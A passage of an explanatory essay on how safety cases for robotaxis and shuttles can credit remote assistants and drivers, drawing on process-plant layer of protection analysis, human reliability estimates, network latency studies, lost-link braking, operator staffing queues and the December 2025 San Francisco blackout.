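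ISO 7856, *Intelligent transport systems — Remote support for low speed automated driving systems* (2025), is more specific. It covers Level 4 vehicles that travel at up to 32 km/h on predefined routes, such as shuttles. Remote driving must start and end at a standstill, stay at or below 6 km/h and last no more than 60 seconds, which limits it to 100 metres. If the connection falls below the required performance, the vehicle stops.

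Remote assistants have a more demanding job. In one scenario, a shuttle needs to leave a bus bay, but its sensors don't cover the area behind it well enough. An assistant checks the cameras and advises when it is safe to start. In others, the assistant checks for cross traffic or reads the traffic signal. ISO classes these tasks as assistance and states that the assistant doesn't perform the driving task. But the shuttle needs help because its sensors are inadequate, so it may have no good way to detect the assistant's mistakes.

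If nobody answers, the shuttle stays in the bay, which is usually harmless. If the assistant wrongly advises it to go, it may pull out in front of a car. If checking for traffic counts as driving, UL 4600 wouldn't provide criteria for crediting the assistant's watchfulness, so a developer following both standards would need a separate argument about the human. ISO 7856 recommends developing the system with functional safety methods and those of ISO 21448.

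ISO is also planning a broader standard that would classify remote monitoring, assistance and driving, and set performance requirements for them, according to an interview with safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir in Future Transport News' *Why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver*.

### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a robotaxi developer starts with this claim:

> Remote operators keep the car safe when it gets stuck.

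A UL 4600 assessor must be independent of the work but can belong to the same company. According to the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team assess the technical substance. This claim would fail on both counts because it doesn't name the roads, explain what the operators do, or set a limit for what counts as "safe".

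> On city streets with speed limits up to 30 mph, a trained remote assistant gets a car out of a blocked lane within two minutes, so the risk of another vehicle hitting it is acceptably low.

This is easier to test, but it takes credit for a human's help with planning a manoeuvre, which is part of the driving task. It also depends on a working link and a free assistant. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, insists that safety must hold even in a communications blackout, and that the vehicle should reduce the danger before it calls for help. The developer can do this by removing the assistant from the argument:

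> On city streets with speed limits up to 30 mph, a car that can't pass a blocked lane stops where drivers behind can see it in time. The risk of another vehicle hitting it stays within the stated limit, even if no assistant responds and the car waits for a recovery crew.

This version is harder to satisfy. If a crew takes 30 minutes to arrive, the car is exposed to traffic for 15 times as long as in the two-minute version. The developer may have to choose better stopping places, exclude some streets or station its crews closer. The claim also ignores the assistants who will, in practice, usually answer. A final version deals with them:

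> On city streets with speed limits up to 30 mph, a car that can't pass a blocked lane stops where drivers behind can see it in time. The risk of another vehicle hitting it stays within the stated limit, even if no remote assistant responds and the car waits for a recovery crew. If an assistant responds, the car moves only after the ADS has checked that the way is clear. The safety case includes harm from wrong answers that pass this check in the total risk, but takes no credit for any risk reduction from correct answers.

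An assessor can trace each sentence to evidence: visibility tests for the stopping places, crew arrival times that include network outages, and trials in which testers deliberately give the ADS bad advice. Cases where the car fails to recognise the blockage need a separate claim, because the car would neither stop nor send the request.

If the developer can't reduce the risk over 30 minutes to an acceptable level, it could still argue for the two-minute version. But it would need to prove, with criteria from outside UL 4600, that an assistant will be available and will get the car moving in time.

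## How process plants credit an operator's response to an alarm

Chemical plants have long had criteria of this kind for people, such as the control-room operators who respond to alarms. In 2001 the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, published a book on layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method for determining how much risk reduction a plant can claim for its safeguards, including human ones.

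### Multiplying the layers

LOPA begins with an initiating event, such as the failure of the gauge that controls the filling of a fuel tank, and an estimate of how often it happens. Each safeguard that could still prevent the accident is a layer with its own probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when needed. The analyst multiplies them:

remaining accidents per year = initiating events per year × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

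Suppose the gauge fails once in ten years. A separate alarm then sounds, and the operator fails to stop the filling one time in ten. An automatic shut-off valve fails one time in 100. The tank overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The analyst compares this result with a target frequency (Chambers, 2016, *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*). If the target is once in 100,000 years, the plant needs to add a layer of protection or improve an existing one.

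The same arithmetic works for a fleet of robots. Suppose the robots get into 100 dangerous events a year, each of which would end in harm if nobody stepped in. If remote operators have a PFD of 0.1, they prevent harm in 90 of them and fail to in the other 10. That 0.1 must be their failure rate on dangerous events, because operators who answer 90 percent of all requests correctly may do much worse on the dangerous ones.

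Multiplying also assumes that the layers fail independently. If the alarm fails whenever the shut-off valve does, perhaps because both use the same power supply, the alarm adds no protection and the tank overflows once in 1,000 years.

### The tests for a human layer

The automation society ISA counts a message on a screen as an alarm only if it signals an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", according to *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016). *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* also requires the operator's response to be specific, independent, dependable and auditable before it counts as an independent protection layer.

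A protection layer is specific if it can prevent the accident in question without help from any other layer. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group wrote after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, requires such a layer to include a means of detecting the danger, working out what to do and doing it in time. A high-level alarm is therefore only part of a layer, which also includes the operator, the screen, any communications between staff, and the valve or pump that stops the flow. Chambers, who helped assess the layer of protection analysis (LOPA) studies that British fuel depots submitted after Buncefield, notes that claims often cover only detection.

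The plant also has to define the operator's action in advance. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) call for a troubleshooting guide for every alarm response the plant takes credit for. The guide covers what operators should do at once, how to decide whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. Everyone who might be on shift has to train on it, including people who cover for holidays and illness.

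To count as a safeguard, an operator's response must be independent of whatever has already failed. If a tank gauge sticks, an alarm from the same gauge can't count. If a valve fails to close, the plant can't take credit for an operator whose only remedy is to close that valve. An operator who forgot to stop filling the tank can't count as the safeguard against that mistake, because the fatigue or overload that caused it may well persist. The same operator can count if the gauge was at fault and a separate alarm sounded.

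Some operators set themselves a reminder for when a tank is nearly full. The fuel storage guidance doesn't count this as a layer of protection, because it relies on the same person who was already supposed to stop the filling. The guidance also warns that operators may come to wait for the reminder. A remote operator supervising a robot could easily develop the same habit and wait for the robot to ask for help.

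To make a layer auditable, the plant has to keep checking that the layer still works, which is easier for hardware than for operators. Chambers gives a device's average probability of failure on demand (PFD) as its rate of hidden dangerous failures multiplied by half the interval between tests. A shut-off valve that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and is tested every year has an average PFD of 0.02 × ½ = 0.01. For an operator, engineers substitute a human error probability, but Chambers puts a question mark after that equation because it is hard to establish whether operators still perform as well as first estimated. Under the fuel storage guidance, plants should have a human equivalent of the functional test, along with training records and emergency exercises.

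### Enough time

Bridges and colleagues, who are process safety consultants, have their own figures for the operator's deadline. They usually want it to fall no later than halfway through the time the process allows. They also want it to be more than 5 minutes away if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than 10 if somebody has to work in the plant. A control-room response therefore suits only hazards that take more than 10 minutes to develop.

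The operator's response time has to cover noticing the alarm, deciding what to do and acting. Bridges and colleagues allow 5 minutes for the decision alone in a simple process with an unambiguous signal, and 10 minutes in a complex one. They allow no credit in LOPA if the fault is novel.

A plant can credit an operator's response to an alarm with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 on expert judgement alone if the operator has at least 15 minutes to respond, has explicit instructions, doesn't have to coordinate an emergency response with others, and gets feedback on whether the action is working. If any of these conditions isn't met, the plant has to support the figure with a calculation or its own data.

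### Why the usual credit is 0.1

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assumes a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 for an operator in a well-designed system. HSE's *Control systems* gives 0.01 as the best achievable figure, which requires exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

Plants rarely claim that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, because a larger claim brings stricter requirements. Under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, ten is the most a plant can claim for an alarm that reaches the operator through its ordinary control system. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats any larger claim as a claim about a safety instrumented system. IEC 61511 allows an operator to be part of such a system, but the plant must then engineer and test the whole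 chain to that standard. The engineering users' association EEMUA, which publishes the alarm guide EEMUA 191, uses the same threshold in its definition of a *Safety Related Alarm*. A claim above ten requires at least Safety Integrity Level 1, the lowest level, and a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.1 for the entire function, including the operator.

The alarm management standard IEC 62682, the international counterpart of the American ISA-18.2, has a class of "highly managed" alarms with extra requirements for training, testing and documentation. HSE expects plants to put an alarm in this class even if they claim a risk reduction factor of ten or less for it.

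LOPA practitioners mostly assign an operator's response a failure probability of 0.1, which Bridges and colleagues treat as the limit for a human layer. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* (Stack and Delanoy, 2010) describes a tool for checking whether an alarm response qualifies for one such credit. The tool does not cover a second credit.

The 0.1 is therefore a conventional limit on the credit a plant can claim, and the plant still has to show that its own operators achieve it. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants do enough to ensure that the response succeeds 90 percent of the time. According to Bridges and colleagues, some companies believe that a procedure and a training programme are enough to claim that success rate.

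They recommend drills instead, and report 98 drills from three companies in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. In each drill, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. No operator failed, and average times ran from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against deadlines of 10 to 30 minutes.

These results are encouraging evidence that operators know what to do. They don't show whether an operator would notice the alarm, because operators learned of it from the card. Each task was also drilled only 5 to 12 times, which is too few to establish a 90 percent success rate for any single task. Bridges and colleagues advise doubling the error rate seen in drills to allow for the stress of a real event, but this has no effect when the observed rate is zero.

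### Building the number from its steps

A remote operator's PFD has to cover all six steps from noticing the problem to the machine's action. Here is an invented set of failure rates, each for cases in which the earlier steps have worked:

| Step | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't notice the danger | 3% |
| The request goes out too late | 2% |
| The link fails | 1% |
| No operator is free in time | 2% |
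| The operator misjudges the scene | 3% |
| The machine acts too late or rejects good advice | 2% |
| **Whole chain** | **12.3%** |

About 12 of the 100 dangerous events end in harm, which puts the total above 0.1 even though none of the individual rates looks alarming. If operators never misjudged a scene, the total would fall only to 9.6 percent. If the software missed 10 percent of dangers instead of 3, the total would rise to 18.7 percent, and no amount of operator training would bring it back below 10 percent.

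Chambers lists the same mistake among the problems in plant studies: analysts consider the operator but leave out the equipment that the operator uses.

### Estimating human error

Engineers can estimate how likely the operator is to fail with human reliability methods, most of which come from nuclear power. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from 1983, breaks a task into small actions and looks up an error probability for each. It also gives probabilities of failing to diagnose an abnormal event in a control room. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) cites these as 1 within the first minute, 0.1 within 20 minutes and 0.01 within 30. Bridges and colleagues cite the THERP handbook for a figure more favorable to the operator, 0.1 after 10 minutes.

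These figures show how steeply reliability can fall when people have to hurry. They shouldn't be used in a robotaxi's safety case, though, because diagnosing a reactor fault is much harder than recognising an empty bag on a road.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) starts with an error rate for a general type of task and multiplies it to account for conditions such as time pressure. HSE cautions that applying HEART requires expertise and is open to user error.

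SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is easier to work through by hand. It assigns a base error probability of 0.01 to diagnosis, which includes any thinking or deciding, and 0.001 to action. The analyst then multiplies each by factors for eight conditions, including available time, stress, training and the quality of the displays.

Suppose a car has stopped across a tram line and a remote operator has barely enough time to work out what to do. Everything else is normal. Barely adequate time multiplies the diagnosis error by 10:

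- Diagnosis: 0.01 × 10 = 0.1
- Action: 0.001
- Combined: 0.1 + 0.001 − (0.1 × 0.001) = 0.1009

One poor condition has removed all of the credit. This covers only the human part, and the failure rate after the first four steps in the table is about 17 percent.

Now suppose that the cameras also don't show the part of the street that matters. SPAR-H multiplies by another 10 for a poor display, which would make the diagnosis error 0.01 × 100 = 1, or certain failure. For such cases, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, give a formula that keeps the result below 1:

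(0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 99 + 1) ≈ 0.50

The operator now fails about half the time. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one problem twice, so an analyst should apply both the time factor and the display factor only if the display would be a problem even with plenty of time.

Such results look more precise than they are. Boring and Blackman found that many of the SPAR-H multipliers came from THERP and others from expert judgement. They also acknowledge that the factors may overlap and may not actually multiply. SPAR-H is more useful for finding which condition most increases the chance of failure than for proving that a PFD is 0.08 rather than 0.12. A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, splits a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, which is closer to what a remote operator does.

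Bridges and colleagues adapted SPAR-H for chemical plants and added a factor for practice. With all other conditions normal, their formula gives an error probability of about 0.022 for a response that an operator practises once a year. The estimate falls with more practice but eventually rises again, to about 0.025 for an operator who gives the same response 40 times a shift, 220 shifts a year. The formula is for plant alarms and may not hold at such volumes, but a rise would be plausible for remote operators who approve nearly identical requests all day.

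### Alarm floods and Milford Haven

On July 24, 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the screens didn't give operators the overview of the process they needed, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. There were also too many alarms for operators to respond effectively. HSE's full investigation found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

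Operators' responses to different alarms can fail together, even though a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 may be reasonable for each alarm considered alone. In an alarm flood, the same few people have to respond to more alarms than they can read, so their responses fail together during the kind of upset in which the plant most needs them. According to Chambers, HSE therefore won't accept a claim for an independent layer if the operator has other demands on their time. Remote operators face a similar problem when a power cut or a storm causes many vehicles to request help at once.

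### What changes when the machine moves

Some of this method carries over easily to robots. A developer can test remote operators in drills, keep records, and refuse to credit a person with correcting their own mistake. Other parts of the method depend on the plant being in a fixed location.

A plant's engineers can list its hazards in advance because the tanks, pipes and chemicals change slowly, and they can then write a guide for each alarm. A robotaxi often requests help because it has encountered something its developer didn't anticipate, and Bridges and colleagues exclude novel faults from LOPA. A remote operator may be very good at solving such problems, but the developer can't define the correct response beforehand or have the operator practise it.

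Plants can also fit a second, independent level sensor, but a remote operator usually relies on the robot's own cameras and software. If that software caused the danger, a strict reading of the plant rules would give the operator no credit.

The safe action is also less certain for a robotaxi than for a process plant. Closing the inlet valve stops a tank from overfilling at any time of day, but stopping a robotaxi can itself endanger people.

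The biggest difference between a process plant and a road vehicle is the time available to respond. Engineers at a fuel depot can calculate how long a tank takes to overflow at its highest filling rate and set the alarm early enough for an operator to act. In the 5 minutes that Bridges and colleagues want for a control-room response, a car at 30 mph travels 2.5 miles. Most dangers on the road have either passed or caused an accident long before then.

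A car that has already stopped across a tram line is a better candidate, since the developer can foresee this hazard, write down the response and practise it. But the time before the next tram varies. Suppose trams come every 10 minutes and can't brake in time, and a remote operator needs 2 minutes to get the car off the track. If the car stops at a random moment, a tram arrives too soon in one case out of five, so the PFD is at least 0.2 even if the link never drops and the operator never makes a mistake. To get it down to 0.1, the operator would have to clear the track within a minute every time.

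## Communication delay and loss of connection

The two minutes that the operator needs to clear the tram line cover seven stages. Only two of them involve the network: the uplink, which carries the request and video to the control room, and the downlink, which carries the answer back. Orientation is the time the operator takes to understand the scene. An operator can prevent harm only if:

detection + uplink + waiting + orientation + decision + downlink + execution < available time

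Available time runs from the first sign of the hazard to the last chance to prevent harm. Here are invented figures for the car on the tram line and for a quick question from a moving car:

| Stage | Quick question | Car on a tram line |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 s | 20 s |
| Uplink | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Waiting for an operator | 0.5 s | 20 s |
| Orientation | 1.5 s | 25 s |
| Decision | 1 s | 15 s |
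| Downlink | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Execution | 1 s | 40 s |
| **Total** | **4.9 s** | **120.4 s** |

On the tram line, cutting the time the software takes to recognise the problem from 20 seconds to 10 would save fifty times as much as doubling the network's speed, which would save 0.2 seconds. The quick question takes about five seconds, during which a car at 35 mph travels 78 metres.

### Network latency and response time

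Senator Markey asked the seven developers how much time passes between a vehicle's request and the start of a human's response, and between the human's input and the vehicle's action. They mostly gave figures for network latency, the time information spends travelling.

In its letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo distinguished network latency from the total time between a request and the advice. Its median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, a small part of the seconds that pass before advice arrives. Markey's office treats the higher overseas figure as a safety concern. The difference adds 0.2 seconds to a round trip, during which a car at 35 mph travels about 3 metres. That would matter a good deal if somebody abroad were steering, but it matters much less for advice that takes several seconds anyway.

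More seriously, Waymo's answer gives only medians and averages. Half of all messages take longer than the median, and the average can be a few seconds even if an occasional message takes a minute. A safety case needs to include how many answers arrive too late.

Among the other developers, May Mobility reported one-way delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500, and Nuro reported 200. Zoox reported a worst case of 333. At Motional, information takes 300 milliseconds to reach the operator but only 80 to get back to the car. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) found a similar imbalance with a one-tenth-scale car on a real wireless network, where delays were about 300 milliseconds from the car and 100 to it. A likely reason is that the car sends video, while the operator sends only short commands.

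Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures. Aurora doesn't rely on its specialists for safety, as Interiano wrote, but Tesla's omission is harder to excuse because its operators can drive the car directly.

Markey's office found no research or federal standard on how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. A single limit would be hard to set, because some answers go out of date much faster than others. If an assistant identifies an object as an empty bag, that is still correct a minute later, but advice that a shuttle can safely leave its bus bay may be out of date within seconds. With Motional's delays and one second for the assistant to react, a car approaching at 30 mph would be about 18 metres closer than it looked on the screen by the time the advice arrived.

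Developers have some protection against outdated advice. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, and Zoox wrote that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Zoox's protection works only if the vehicle can detect the conflict. The shuttle in the bus bay may not be able to, since it needs an assistant because it can't see well enough behind itself.

### Sorting hazards by available time

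An operator can help only if their response takes effect in the time available. For example, a developer might find from its logs that no response takes effect within 5 seconds of the first sign of danger, but that 95 percent do within 60 seconds.

| Available time | Can an operator prevent the harm? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | Never | A child runs into the road; the car ahead brakes hard; another driver runs a red light |
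| 5 to 60 seconds | Sometimes | A car creeps towards a flooded underpass; a car stops in a live lane with traffic some way behind |
| Over 60 seconds | Usually | Water slowly rises around a parked car; a car blocks a fire station before any call comes in |

The boundaries would differ for another developer, or for the same developer on a busy night. "Usually" also applies only if the software notices the danger and the operator judges it correctly.

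For the middle group, the logs provide a lower limit for the probability of failure on demand. If 60 percent of answers take effect within 20 seconds, operators are too late for at least 40 percent of hazards that leave 20 seconds. Even if every answer is correct and the link never drops, the probability of failure is therefore at least 0.4, compared with the 0.1 usually claimed for an operator in a process plant.

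A vehicle can sometimes move a hazard into a group that allows a slower response without help from the operator. A robotaxi that fails to read a traffic light 78 metres away will reach it in five seconds at 35 mph, but in about 12 seconds at 15 mph. If it stops at the line, it can wait for an answer as long as the stop remains safe. Most of the safety credit then belongs to the ADS, because it avoided the collision by slowing down early, before the operator answered.

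### Experiments on delay in remote driving

A remote driver uses each new image to correct the last movement of the wheel, so even a short delay can interfere with steering. Markey's office cites a 2019 experiment as evidence that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

*Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) reports a study in which 28 people drove a simulator with no added delay and with added round-trip delays of 300 and 600 milliseconds, split equally between the two directions. The simulator itself added 67 milliseconds. On a slalom course, the median speed fell from 20 km/h without added delay to 18 km/h with the shorter delay and 15 km/h with the longer one, and participants turned the wheel further. On a gentler winding road, the shorter delay made little difference but the longer one did. Neither delay had a significant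 effect on parking.

Neumeier concluded that a *round trip* under 300 milliseconds is good enough for skilled, trained drivers. Anyone who compares a company's one-way latency with that limit will be too generous by about half. Waymo's 250 milliseconds from abroad would seem to pass, for example, although the round trip takes about 500. (Waymo doesn't use remote drivers, so the limit doesn't apply to its service.)

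Newer experiments broadly agree that short delays are tolerable:

- Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, had 29 students drive through a simulated town with pedestrians, traffic lights and overtaking. A total delay of 150 milliseconds was not significantly worse than 50. An overlay that predicted the car's true position didn't help either, perhaps because there was so little to improve.
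- Lim, Hwang and colleagues tested 20 people with delays from 0 to 900 milliseconds. Performance held steady up to 300 milliseconds and then changed.
- In a trial over a 5G mobile network, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured delays of up to 750 milliseconds between a steering command and the vehicle's response, partly because of the steering system. It judged the vehicle safe only below 20 km/h.

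Musicant and colleagues also reviewed earlier work in which a delay of 500 milliseconds cut driving speed by 30 percent and more than doubled the deviation from the intended path. With long delays, people tend to "move and wait", making a small movement and watching for its effect before making another. This is sensible for a robot in an empty yard, but a car in traffic can't keep pausing.

Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, tested longer delays on 25 people. Their simulator took about 413 milliseconds to show the effect of a steering movement without added network delay, and 500 to 700 milliseconds with it. With the longer added delay, drivers corrected their steering more often and crashed 2.3 times as often, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the crash ratio ran from 0.7 to 7.6. The experiment was too small to show whether the delay raised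 or lowered the crash rate.

Small samples also limit the reassuring results. The fact that 29 students drive about equally well with two delays doesn't establish that the longer delay is safe, because serious mistakes are rare and a crash in a simulator has no real consequences. The experiments are better evidence that delay does more harm in harder manoeuvres. A developer that wants safety credit for remote driving should test its own drivers on its own manoeuvres, with the delays that occur on its real network.

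The test also has to include the whole delay. "Glass-to-glass latency" is the time from the camera lens to the operator's screen, which includes capturing, compressing, decoding and displaying the image. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 to 150 milliseconds as the usual target for the end-to-end delay in remote driving. The Munich simulator's 413-millisecond delay far exceeded that target, even without a network.

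### Variable delay, frozen video and coverage gaps

A driver can learn to steer slightly early if the delay is always 200 milliseconds, but this is much harder if the delay varies between 100 and 500. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the research, states that long and variable latency makes effective remote operation nearly impossible. Neumeier's experiment didn't confirm that variable delay is worse than constant delay, but participants drove a different course in the variable condition, so the comparison is weak.

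Neumeier also measured mobile networks from cars on German roads. Median latency on some test drives was about 31 milliseconds, but the networks varied so much that remote driving would have been difficult to keep available at all times. A developer that reports only its median latency would miss this problem.

Limited bandwidth also forces the vehicle to compress its video more heavily, which removes detail from the image. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which heavy compression lengthened operators' reaction times. A poor connection can therefore delay the operator's response both by slowing the video's transmission and by making the video harder to interpret.

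Video can also freeze, which is especially dangerous if the screen keeps showing the last image, because a frozen picture of an empty street looks like a live one. The control room's software can guard against this by checking the time stamp on each image, warning the operator when images stop arriving, and refusing commands based on old ones. Tesla's system checks the connection quality before it accepts commands, but the connection can still fail a second later.

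Cauchi and colleagues drove a car in laps at about 30 km/h in Modena, Italy, while it sent the same video over 5G and over short-range radio to roadside units. The short-range radio was reliable and faster than 5G within its coverage, but packets went missing when the car left that area. The 5G link covered more of the route but also had gaps. Sending the video over both links helps when their gaps are in different places.

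Developers can plan around known gaps in coverage. Neumeier proposes approving only routes with adequate coverage and lowering the vehicle's speed as latency rises. Both measures reduce the risk, but coverage on an approved route can still worsen, for example when the crowd at a football match congests the network.

### What a vehicle can do when the link drops

A vehicle with a working ADS mostly loses advice when the link fails. Waymo's cars can continue driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and if one of Waymo's control centres fails, another takes over. Motional's and Nuro's vehicles also bring themselves to a safe state. Markey's office takes such stops as a sign that the vehicles rely on timely human help. The stops may just be a precaution, as Motional says, but the developer still has to show that the vehicle can stop safely without help.

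A remotely driven vehicle without an ADS has no driver once the link fails. The vehicle takes a moment to detect the failure, and its designers have to decide how long it should wait before reacting. Continuing without a driver is unacceptable, so many of these vehicles are designed to brake to a stop in the lane.

Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, examined the danger this creates for the vehicle behind. Its driver can see a red light or a pedestrian and expect the car ahead to brake, but can't see a lost connection. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision only if:

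gap > speed × reaction time

At 50 km/h with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap must be at least 21 metres. Many drivers follow more closely than that.

Brettin and colleagues took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight urban road. In each scene, they simulated a lost connection in the front vehicle and braked it either at 3.41 m/s², a firm but not maximum stop, or at half that rate. The vehicle behind then braked at 3.41 m/s² after a set reaction time. These are the shares of scenes that ended in a collision:

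| Following driver's reaction time | Firm braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 6% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 37% |

A second model of driver behaviour produced even higher rates at the longer reaction times. These figures don't predict how often a lost connection would cause a crash, because many of the scenes are successive moments from the same pair of vehicles, the simulated drivers can't swerve, and the simulation doesn't cover how often links fail or how often another vehicle is following. Brettin and colleagues offer the results only as evidence that such collisions are plausible, but the results do show that a developer can't assume stopping in the lane is safe.

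Gentler braking helps the driver behind but doubles the stopping distance, from about 28 to 57 metres at 50 km/h. While the vehicle is stopping, nobody is watching the road ahead, and a vehicle that can't steer itself may drift out of its lane.

Another approach, the "free corridor", shows the remote driver the path the vehicle would follow if the link failed, and the driver has to keep that path clear. A long corridor may force the vehicle to travel unreasonably slowly, but shortening it requires almost full braking, which brings back the risk of a rear-end collision. The approach also can't account for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van after the link fails.

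Ordinary driver assistance doesn't solve the problem of a lost connection. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a collision is imminent, and Level 1 and 2 systems need a human to supervise them, which the remote operator can no longer do.

Low speed helps more than any of these. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph for direct remote control, a car braking at 3.41 m/s² stops in about 3 metres. A developer may be able to justify remote driving to move a car out of a bad position at walking pace, even if the same link and driver would be unacceptable at 50 km/h.

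At higher speeds, a safety case that credits remote drivers must also subtract the harm caused by lost links. Suppose a fleet loses the link 1,000 times a year during remote driving, and the vehicle stops each time. If another vehicle is following closely in 200 of those cases, and 5 percent of those 200 stops cause a collision, lost links cause 10 collisions a year. The remote drivers would have to prevent more than 10 comparable collisions a year to reduce the overall risk.

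The most robust solution is a vehicle that can carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre without the link. In their paper on where to allow remote operation, Brettin and colleagues quote BSI Flex 1886, British guidance on remotely operated vehicles, which calls for enough on-board self-driving ability to do this. The guidance describes stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios". A better manoeuvre is difficult to design, but it lets the developer base its safety argument on equipment it can test and control, rather than on a mobile network that someone else owns.

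## Staffing and sudden surges in requests for help

A vehicle with a good connection still has to wait if every remote operator is busy with another vehicle. The car on the tram line waited 20 seconds for an operator, but that figure was based on an ordinary day. The wait depends on how many other vehicles are asking for help at the same time.

### Workload and waiting time

A control room's workload is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes an operator spends on each. If 100 requests arrive per minute and each takes half a minute, 50 operators are busy on average. Having exactly 50 on duty wouldn't be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and idle time in a quiet minute can't be used in a busy one.

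In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 vehicles. Outsiders can't calculate the agents' workload, because all seven developers refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often remote staff help their vehicles. The calculations here therefore assume that a request takes 30 seconds on average and that any of the 70 agents can answer it. Together, the agents can then handle 140 requests a minute.

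Call centres estimate waits with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. For N operators and a workload of A, the chance that a request has to wait is:

P(wait) = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)! + X), where X = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

The average wait is P(wait) × handling time / (N − A). For 70 agents and 30-second requests, this gives:

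| Requests per minute | Agents' time in use | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 80% | 5% | 0.1 s |
| 126 | 90% | 29% | 1.2 s |
| 133 | 95% | 57% | 5 s |
| 138 | 99% | 86% | 26 s |
| Over 140 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

From the first row to the fourth, requests rise by 23 percent and the average wait grows about 260-fold. A manager who sees agents coping easily with 112 requests a minute could badly misjudge how they would cope with 138.

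The formula holds only if vehicles request help independently of one another. Suppose 1,500 requests arrive at once. The 70 agents need nearly 11 minutes to answer them all, even if no more arrive. They answer only 280 in the first two minutes, so if a safety case relies on an answer within that time, the operators fail for at least 81 percent of the requests.

Other vehicles will also request help while agents clear the backlog. Clearing the same backlog takes 21 minutes if these ordinary requests already take up half of the agents' time, and 107 minutes if they take up 90 percent.

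*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a support centre whose requests arrive in batches, as they would if a system simulated several situations a car might encounter next and sent each one to a different operator. A manager can use the model to staff for either a high chance that at least one operator is free when a batch arrives, or a high chance that enough are free for the whole batch. A safety case needs the second, stricter target, because the last car in the queue may be in a dangerous place, such as on a tram line.

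Daw and colleagues concluded that remote centres would need far fewer people than a safety driver in every car would. But their staffing calculations assume that batches of requests arrive independently, which leaves out an event that affects a whole city.

Goodall considered that kind of event 17 months before one happened. He estimated that if all US driving were automated, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could handle the average demand. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at an average moment, so the whole country's operators couldn't help them all at once. The estimate uses Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate in California as a rough stand-in for how often driverless cars request help, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by a sizeable amount.

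### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote human agent to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

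The city's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. Together, the two filings give this timeline:

- **2:20 p.m.** Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic. They have to move it so that more units can get through.
- **About 5 p.m.** Confirmation requests rise well above the usual number. Answers slow down, and some cars stay where they are at dark junctions.
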